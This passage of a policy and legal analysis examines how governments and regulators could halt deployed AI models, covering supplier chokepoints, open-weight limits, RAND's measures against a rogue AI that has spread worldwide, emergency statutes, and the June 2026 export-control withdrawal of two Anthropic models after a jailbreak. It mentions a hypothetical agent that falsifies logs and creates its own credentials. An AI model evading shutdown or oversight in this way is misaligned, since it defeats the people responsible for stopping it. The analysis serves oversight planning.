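Thousands of deployers depend on the same few suppliers, so control may be less dispersed than the number of deployers suggests. In the British survey of financial firms, three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. An official who could persuade or compel those three might not need to contact most of the banks.

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June supports this view, because the company cut them off for every customer without asking any hospital or bank to do anything. One company may also control several of the six points. If the scheduling vendor used a Google model on Google's cloud, Google could stop both the model and the program, and its staff could disconnect the processors that run them. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to imposing restrictions at data centres.

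The argument is convincing for a known model that runs only on its provider's servers, because a government has to reach only one company and it hardly matters how dispersed the users are. The argument is less convincing for AI as a whole. The British figure counts relationships rather than the amount of computing behind them, and it covers one sector in one country. To stop every product built on a particular model, a cloud company would also have to know which of its customers were using that model.

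Large suppliers also can't always limit a cutoff to its intended target, as the June withdrawal showed. If the cloud company suspended the scheduling vendor's account, all 40 hospitals could lose the agent, and the vendor might switch to a smaller cloud company the same afternoon.

Open-weight models weaken the argument further. If the vendor had downloaded one and put it on its rented servers, it would control both the program and the model, and the developer would have no part in running the agent. The cloud company could still shut down the servers, but it would have to find them first. Barnett and colleagues rate software for monitoring or restricting what customers run as low in readiness and easier to subvert than other methods.

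If the hospital ran the agent on a computer in its basement, the cloud company would have no control over it either. The hospital could still stop its own copy, but an outside authority would need the hospital's cooperation or would have to cut the electricity to a building with patients and emergency generators.

Barnett and colleagues point out that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very difficult once malicious actors or the public have its trained parameters. The measures they consider apply before that happens. Governments could limit the release of models with high-risk capabilities, which needs no new technology. Developers could make models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be useless without it, but Barnett and colleagues rate that technology's readiness as low.

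Private deployments of closed models are a smaller gap. The developer usually knows which customer has a copy and can at least give investigators a name. But it may have no way to switch the copy off, as in the Brown scenario and at the Pentagon.

An American company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests from anywhere, so foreign hosting matters less for that model. It matters more when a foreign data centre holds a copy, because American officials could ask the host or its government for help but couldn't count on either to obey an American order.

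### Measures with global reach

If copies of a dangerous system had spread to many countries, approaching companies one at a time might not work. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three extreme measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. They are meant for an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and a fault in a scheduling agent would not justify them.

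One way to cut off a running AI system is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and respond with nuclear weapons.

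Shutting down the internet would mean disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or disconnecting its cables. The easiest target is the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. However, stored copies of the records would probably keep most websites reachable for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

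Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. The rest could take other routes, including satellites and private connections. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they depend on, and the AI would still run on the machines it had already reached. People would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate their work.

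The remaining measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing resources it needs, while others would find and delete it. These tools are speculative and might themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. Governments would do better to coordinate their plans before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one. If responders can identify specific targets, Vermeer expects less destructive options, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres, to work better. The Brown study suggests that even cutting power could be slow.

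## General emergency powers and the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A company that controls a cutoff point may refuse to use it, or may want a legal order first in case its customers sue. Congress has passed no law on halting AI, so American officials would have to use emergency statutes written for trade, communications and military supply. These statutes aren't tied to one sector, and a single order under them could affect both hospitals and banks.

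### Powers that apply in every sector

The table compares five American powers with a British one. Most of them have never been used against an AI model, so the times are estimates based on the steps each law requires.

| Power | Trigger | Whom it can bind | Time needed | Used to stop an AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A security risk from foreign access to a technology | The company that receives the order | Immediate once the company has the letter | Yes, in June 2026 |
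| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared national emergency over a largely foreign threat | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | A day or so in theory; months in some past cases | No, but presidents have used it against foreign apps and software |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed emergency for radio; war or the threat of war for wire | Owners of radio and wire facilities | A day or so to issue; longer to carry out | No |
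| Defense Production Act | A need connected with national defence | Suppliers of materials, services and facilities | Days, with a separate order for each company | No |
| Emergency injunction | A legal claim and a threat of irreparable harm | The defendant and those acting with it | Hours to days, once someone has a case ready | No known order against a widely used model |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | An urgent threat of serious damage that existing law can't meet | Anyone in the UK | Hours to days | No; ministers have never used it for anything |

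The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An order could forbid a cloud company from renting computers to a foreign firm running a dangerous AI agent. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud services. The Act would be much harder to apply to a faulty American model in an American hospital. It also exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, partly because of that exemption.

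The Commerce Department had more success in June 2024, when it used rules based on IEEPA to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling software in the United States. But Kaspersky could keep updating its products for about 100 days, and customers could go on using the copies they had.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close communications facilities. The President can close radio stations in a national emergency, but must proclaim a state or threat of war to close facilities for wire communication, which is closer to what connects a data centre. President Roosevelt issued orders under the section during the Second World War, but no president is known to have used it to take an internet service offline. An order to do so would go to network operators, who could cut a data centre off from its customers while the model inside kept running. Unless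 the operators could separate the traffic, they would also cut off everyone else in the building.

Hegseth threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The Act might also support an order to stop running a model. It allows the President to put defence work ahead of civilian work and to allocate services and facilities, and Commerce's regulations allow directives forbidding a company to use particular facilities. An official could perhaps order a cloud company to hand over machines for defence work, displacing the model that runs on them. A court might well call that a pretext, since the Act exists to secure supplies. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them. So far, the government has used the Act in AI policy mainly to gather information. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order that made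 developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Colgan and colleagues argue that the realistic way to compel an unwilling firm is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. For a longer injunction, the applicant must show that it will probably win the case, and the judge weighs the harm to both sides and the public interest. However great the danger, the applicant needs a legal claim, such as fraud or computer intrusion.

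In 2010, at Microsoft's request, a judge in Virginia ordered a registry company to cut off 277 web domains that criminals used to control a network of hijacked computers. Microsoft could give the judge an exact list of the domains. In the Brown scenario, the agent has falsified the logs and created its own credentials, so an applicant might take weeks to assemble a comparable list.

Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closest of the six powers to a general power to halt AI. It covers emergencies that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, including disruption to money, energy, communications or health services. In such an emergency, the government can make regulations that prohibit specified activities and make it a crime to disobey. It could use one set of regulations to order every British bank, hospital and utility to stop using a named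 model.

The regulations must be proportionate, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days. Ministers didn't use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Regulations would be hard to enforce against a provider with no staff or servers in Britain. A British hospital could obey them only if it knew which model its software used.

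Export controls have the advantage of speed, though they seem an odd way to stop a model inside the United States because they govern what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. The Commerce Department can tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular item by sending an *is informed* letter, without consulting the public first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026).

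### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, had *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, especially those about cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations defending computer networks could use it.

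Anthropic's relations with the White House were already strained. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without any such threat.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90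 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. An Anthropic spokesperson also described the deadline to Politico, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

The government set the 90-minute deadline by telephone, and it expired at 2:30 p.m. with Fable still available. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the deadline passed almost three hours before the company had a legal order to obey. The order took effect immediately, and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived and about a day after Amazon's call.

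In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to them. Its other models stayed available.

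### The stated grounds and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain how the jailbreak added to that risk, and Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

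Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, consisting essentially of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which network defenders do every day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described tests in which older and weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company warned that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases if the same standard were applied across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

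Anthropic had a stake in these results. One outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government's response was disproportionate. But one official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the government had used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

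Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that the department's decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). The government has published no such assessment, so outsiders have only the department's general assurance and detailed tests from Anthropic, which wanted the models restored.

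### The conditions for return

Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

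Lutnick's letter of 26 June gives only a rough idea of what Anthropic had to do. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the secretary was satisfied with the safeguards and noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, so it is unclear which of them Commerce had insisted on.

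Perez points out that access returned in steps, each based on evidence, and that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover how to restore access after a halt. In this case, the two sides had to improvise the process while customers waited.

### How far the June case generalises

The case is good evidence that one order to one company can stop a model everywhere within hours, if the company controls access to the model and is willing to obey.

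The order did not affect other companies' models. If Anthropic was right that several of them could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report, the withdrawal removed very little of the capability that worried officials.

Copies outside the provider's control are harder to stop, because a letter to the developer wouldn't affect them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on published models, but only at the right chokepoints. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which may put many open-weight models outside this power.

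Anthropic turned down requests on Friday morning and let a telephone deadline pass, but it obeyed the written order the same evening, so the case did not test a company determined to resist. If Anthropic had ignored the written order, prosecutors could have brought charges while the model kept running. Officials would still have needed a court order or help from the cloud companies to switch it off.

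The worldwide halt also depended on Anthropic lacking reliable records of its users' nationality. A provider that could verify nationality would have been able to comply fully while still serving Americans, and since June every large provider has had a commercial reason to build such a check. Export controls may therefore be less effective at halting AI domestically the next time an official tries them.

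### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in Commerce's regulations, covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. But Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

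Both provisions apply only if something has been exported or transferred. A Fable user types a request and receives an answer, while the model stays on its servers. Commerce took the position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls do not cover it.

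Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreign national the program as an export of the source. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for banning all foreign use.

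Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. An official who wanted to use this power again could expect a cooperative company to comply quickly, but couldn't be confident of winning if the company contested the order.

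### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepts that Commerce had a plausible legal argument but objects that the law does not specify how dangerous a model must be before officials can switch it off, or what process they must follow. Rozenshtein calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards. The reference to personalities is fair, since officials complained to Axios about Anthropic's attitude as well as its safeguards, and one source thought the dispute might end with an "attitude fix".

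Kessler defended the lack of process. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he told the committee that is-informed letters don't need their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. In a real emergency, though, waiting for three more departments to approve a letter could easily add days. Officials could still act quickly if they were required to publish their reasons soon afterwards, and this would answer much of Rozenshtein's criticism.

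Anthropic has begun drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack and how easy it is to find. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to act, but they might hesitate to rely on one written by the companies it would apply to.

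### Executive Order 14409 and the delay of GPT-5.6

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as *covered frontier models*. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

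The order gives nobody the power to halt a model and does not define "covered frontier model". Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statutory basis, according to an analysis in Just Security. But the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact, so it did not prevent Lutnick from using export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

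In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to a delay without being ordered to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this a short-term step and objects to making it the long-term default.

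After more government testing, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model publicly two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that anyone had given clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted". That seems legally correct, since Perez traces the arrangement to voluntary testing agreements. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's best models off the market. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

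In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for that route but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

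## What regulators of electricity, finance and health can order stopped

The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June by writing to their supplier. The agencies that regulate electricity, finance and health mostly deal with the firms that use a product, and some of them can issue a binding order within hours. But lawmakers designed each agency's powers for an older danger, such as a blackout or a faulty pacemaker, so an agency can halt an AI model only where the model is part of something the agency already regulates.

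### Alerts and standards for the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each standard and can order NERC to propose one by a set date. Either body can enforce approved standards against companies that own, operate or use the grid, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day.

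A new standard takes months or years, so NERC sends alerts about urgent problems. *NERC Alert*, a guide from NERC's regional partner ReliabilityFirst, describes three levels. A Level 1 alert, or *industry advisory*, only passes on information. A Level 2 alert, or *recommendation*, proposes specific action, and recipients must reply. NERC's board must approve a Level 3 alert, or *essential action*, before it goes out. Recipients must acknowledge it and report on their progress, but they don't have to take the action.

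NERC has used both higher alert levels for data centres. In September 2025 it sent a Level 2 alert about very large electricity users, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for them. The Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), followed on 4 May 2026. It gave recipients a week to acknowledge it and until 3 August to report, but there was no penalty for ignoring its seven recommended actions. One was for grid operators to set up direct communication with data centres and give them instructions when an emergency threatened. The alert went to companies that plan, own and operate the grid. It had no direct effect on the data centres, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

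NERC was worried about data centres disconnecting too suddenly. In several incidents in 2024 and 2025, their demand fell by more than a gigawatt within seconds. On 22 July 2026, about 3.8 gigawatts dropped off in Northern Virginia after a power line fault that the grid's protective equipment had cleared normally. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Ordering many data centres to shut down at the same moment would risk causing the kind of disturbance that NERC is trying to prevent.

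Six days before that event, FERC had ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for data centres by 31 December. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explained that voluntary timelines did not offer enough certainty. The August draft would require the owner of a large data centre to obey a grid operator's instructions, according to Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT. The draft covered sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. In October the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reported that NERC sent its proposal to FERC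 in November.

If FERC approves the standards, a grid operator will be able to telephone a large data centre and lawfully order it to cut its demand. This would be faster than going to court, but the order would cover only power drawn from the grid. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command to change or maintain the state of grid equipment, so a data centre could obey by switching to its own generators and keep running the same model. Sites below 50 megawatts would be exempt. NERC was considering a threshold of 20 megawatts in May, and the increase probably exempts more of the sites that run models, which Colgan and colleagues describe as smaller than those that train them.

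The draft might also help a halt by giving officials a rough list of where inference takes place, although the list wouldn't identify any models. Owners would have to tell grid planners what they expect to use their computers for, and the May alert suggested collecting percentages for AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining.

Utilities also use AI themselves, and NERC's cybersecurity standards cover some of that use. FERC's 2026 audits raised the question of what access AI tools have to protected systems, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities. FERC could penalise a utility for giving a tool improper access, but it would have more trouble acting if a tool with proper access began giving wrong answers. Utilities must keep a record of the approved software on important systems and control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change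 Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change a tool's behaviour by updating the model behind it, without altering anything in that record. FERC can't pursue the vendor instead. When it ordered a supply-chain security standard in 2016, it said the standard should not impose obligations directly on suppliers.

### The Energy Department's emergency orders

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency. The usual triggers are a jump in demand or a shortage of power. The statute also covers emergencies with "other causes", but the remedy is still to supply electricity.

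The Department of Energy answers requests for orders quickly. ERCOT asked for an order on 24 January 2026 and received it the same day, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM waited one day for an order in May, according to a later department notice. When PJM asked on 3 July to extend an order made for a heatwave, the department answered the same day. The department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) let PJM require data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators, as a last resort before cutting off anyone's power. It exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment plants and similar facilities, and it expired after four days.

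These orders can take a data centre off the grid, but its computers can keep running on its own generators. Section 202(c) is a poor basis for ordering those generators shut down unless there is also an electricity shortage.

Grid operators can cut off customers on their own authority when supply runs out. Every part of the grid has exactly one *reliability coordinator*, which NERC's rules call the "highest level of authority" for keeping that area running. A coordinator that hears of an emergency from another operator must warn its neighbours within 30 minutes. Civilian AI has no equivalent rules on who is in charge and who must warn whom. In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, known as the "kill switch" bill, which requires new large users to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their demand in an emergency. Officials may use this equipment only to protect the grid, and it doesn't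 turn off the user's own generators.

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer to covering an AI emergency. The President must first declare a *grid security emergency* in writing. The Energy Secretary can then order emergency measures without notice or a hearing. The order can bind NERC and any owner, operator or user of critical grid infrastructure for up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it if the President agrees. No secretary is known to have issued such an order.

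The definition of a grid security emergency covers physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses, geomagnetic storms and malicious acts carried out by electronic communication. If criminals used an AI agent to break into control rooms, the Secretary could order every affected utility to disconnect the compromised software. An accidental defect in a forecasting model wouldn't qualify, because nobody acted maliciously. Loss of control is harder to classify, because lawyers would have to decide whether an agent acting on its own can commit a malicious act. They might have to decide this while the agent still had access to the control rooms.

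### What securities regulators can stop

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets. It can suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days, without a hearing, if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it. It can also close an exchange for up to 90 days, but it must notify the President, who can veto the closure.

The SEC's power to issue emergency orders is more flexible. During a major market disturbance, or when one threatens, it can restrict almost any activity that securities law covers. An order takes effect immediately and lasts up to ten business days, and the SEC can extend it to a total of 30 calendar days. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC banned short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) in the shares of almost 800 financial companies. That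 ban stopped a practice at every firm in the country at once, so the SEC could plausibly forbid brokers to place trades chosen by a named AI model. The model's provider would not have to act, and its other customers could keep using the model.

Some stock market halts are automatic. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes. They do so again if the fall reaches 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. These market-wide halts, called *circuit breakers*, stopped trading on four days in March 2020. A separate mechanism pauses trading in a single share for at least five minutes if its price moves too far too fast. In either case, trading programs keep running and can resume trading when the pause ends.

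The SEC relies on brokers to stop a faulty trading program before it does damage. Its 2010 market access rule requires them to check each order automatically before it reaches an exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes, and brokers must control the checks directly. EU rules go further and require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Both sets of rules apply whether or not the program uses AI.

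### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The stockbroker Knight Capital was already subject to the market access rule when it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight had written new software for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the company's eight order-routing servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code for Power Peg was still on the eighth server.

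When the market opened, the setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending orders because it did not register that Knight had already filled them. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares.

Knight's staff owned the servers, had the authority to turn them off and were watching the company lose about $10 million a minute, but they didn't know what was wrong. They tried removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which left the old code there too, and those servers also started running Power Peg. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent employees 97 automated emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set them up as alarms.

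No regulator ordered Knight to stop. The exchange later cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. In October 2013, after a competitor had taken Knight over, the SEC fined the company $12 million in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. It found that Knight lacked adequate controls and had no proper procedure for responding to such an incident.

Knight took 45 minutes to find the problem, even though it had both the legal power and the technical access that Perez fears will be split between different parties in an AI emergency. A bank whose trading agent runs on another company's model would have to look for a similar problem in software it can't inspect.

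### Bank supervisors and their reach over suppliers

An American bank answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, depending on its charter. Each can issue a *temporary cease-and-desist order* while it pursues a longer case against a bank. The regulator must formally charge the bank with breaking the law or with an unsafe practice, and conclude that the conduct is likely to make the bank insolvent, drain or weaken it significantly, or harm its depositors before the case ends. The order takes effect on delivery, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to set it aside.

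A supervisor could use this power against a bank whose AI model was approving large numbers of bad loans. It would have a weaker case against a bank whose model gave customers wrong answers about their mortgages, since those errors might never threaten the bank. Each order applies to only one bank, so a defect at 500 banks would need 500 orders from several agencies. Supervisors would probably try persuasion first, and it might well work, because few banks want to defy their examiners.

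Under the Bank Service Company Act, supervisors can examine and regulate certain services that a bank buys from outside as if the bank performed them itself. The Act covers "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions", which is broad enough to include many uses of an AI model. In April 2011 supervisors issued orders against two companies that served mortgage lenders, Lender Processing Services and MERSCORP, but both had consented. No supervisor has tested whether it could force an unwilling AI company to withdraw a model. Such an order would cover only services to banks. The regulator of credit unions has lacked this power over suppliers since its temporary version expired at the end of 2001, and it has repeatedly asked Congress for a new one.

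### Critical suppliers in the EU and the UK

European lawmakers have dealt more directly with finance's dependence on a few technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is separate from its AI Act, has applied since January 2025. Under it, EU regulators oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies and included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

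Under DORA, an overseer can investigate a critical supplier and recommend changes, and the supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them. The overseer can impose daily fines of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. If the risk remains, national regulators can, as a last resort, require banks and insurers to suspend their use of the service, but must give them time to carry out their exit plans. A regulator could use this power to halt a model throughout its country's financial sector. The procedure is much better suited to long-standing weaknesses at a supplier than to a sudden defect.

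British law lets financial regulators give orders directly to a supplier once the Treasury has designated it a *critical third party*. They can direct it to do something or to stop doing it, and they can ban it from serving financial firms if it breaks their rules. This is the clearest power over a supplier in any of the three sectors, and it could probably take effect quickly. The rules came into force on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury still hadn't designated any company by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee complained about this.

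### Recalls of medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt the use of a medical device across the United States. Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm to health, it orders the responsible company, usually the manufacturer, to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing, which normally takes place within ten days of the order.

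After the hearing, or if the company doesn't ask for one, FDA can turn the order into a mandatory recall with a timetable and regular progress reports. A software recall may only require the manufacturer to install a corrected version, not take the device back. FDA cannot order a device recalled from hospitals if removing it would put patients at greater risk than leaving it there. It rarely has to use these powers, because manufacturers nearly always recall devices voluntarily.

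The FDA order binds the manufacturer but not the hospital. A hospital that kept using the device would be defying only the manufacturer's warning, although it would be in serious legal trouble if a patient were hurt. The order probably wouldn't bind the supplier of an AI model inside the device either, because whether a product counts as a device depends largely on its intended use. If a manufacturer builds a dose calculator on a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the manufacturer has made a medical device and OpenAI probably hasn't, so OpenAI could keep serving the model to everyone else.

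### Hospital software that is not a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 put much of the AI in hospitals outside FDA's authority. The Act excludes software for administrative work, including scheduling and billing, from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes most electronic records, and software that advises doctors in a way that lets them check the reasons for a recommendation. Software that analyses medical images is still a device. Hospitals' predictive tools may or may not be devices. In January 2026 FDA issued new guidance that leaves more advisory software unregulated.

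FDA can regain control of some excluded software if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but it must first publish a proposal and allow at least 30 days for comment. This procedure covers software that keeps patient records or advises doctors, but not administrative software. The surgical scheduling agent that postponed urgent operations would therefore remain outside FDA's jurisdiction even if it harmed many patients.

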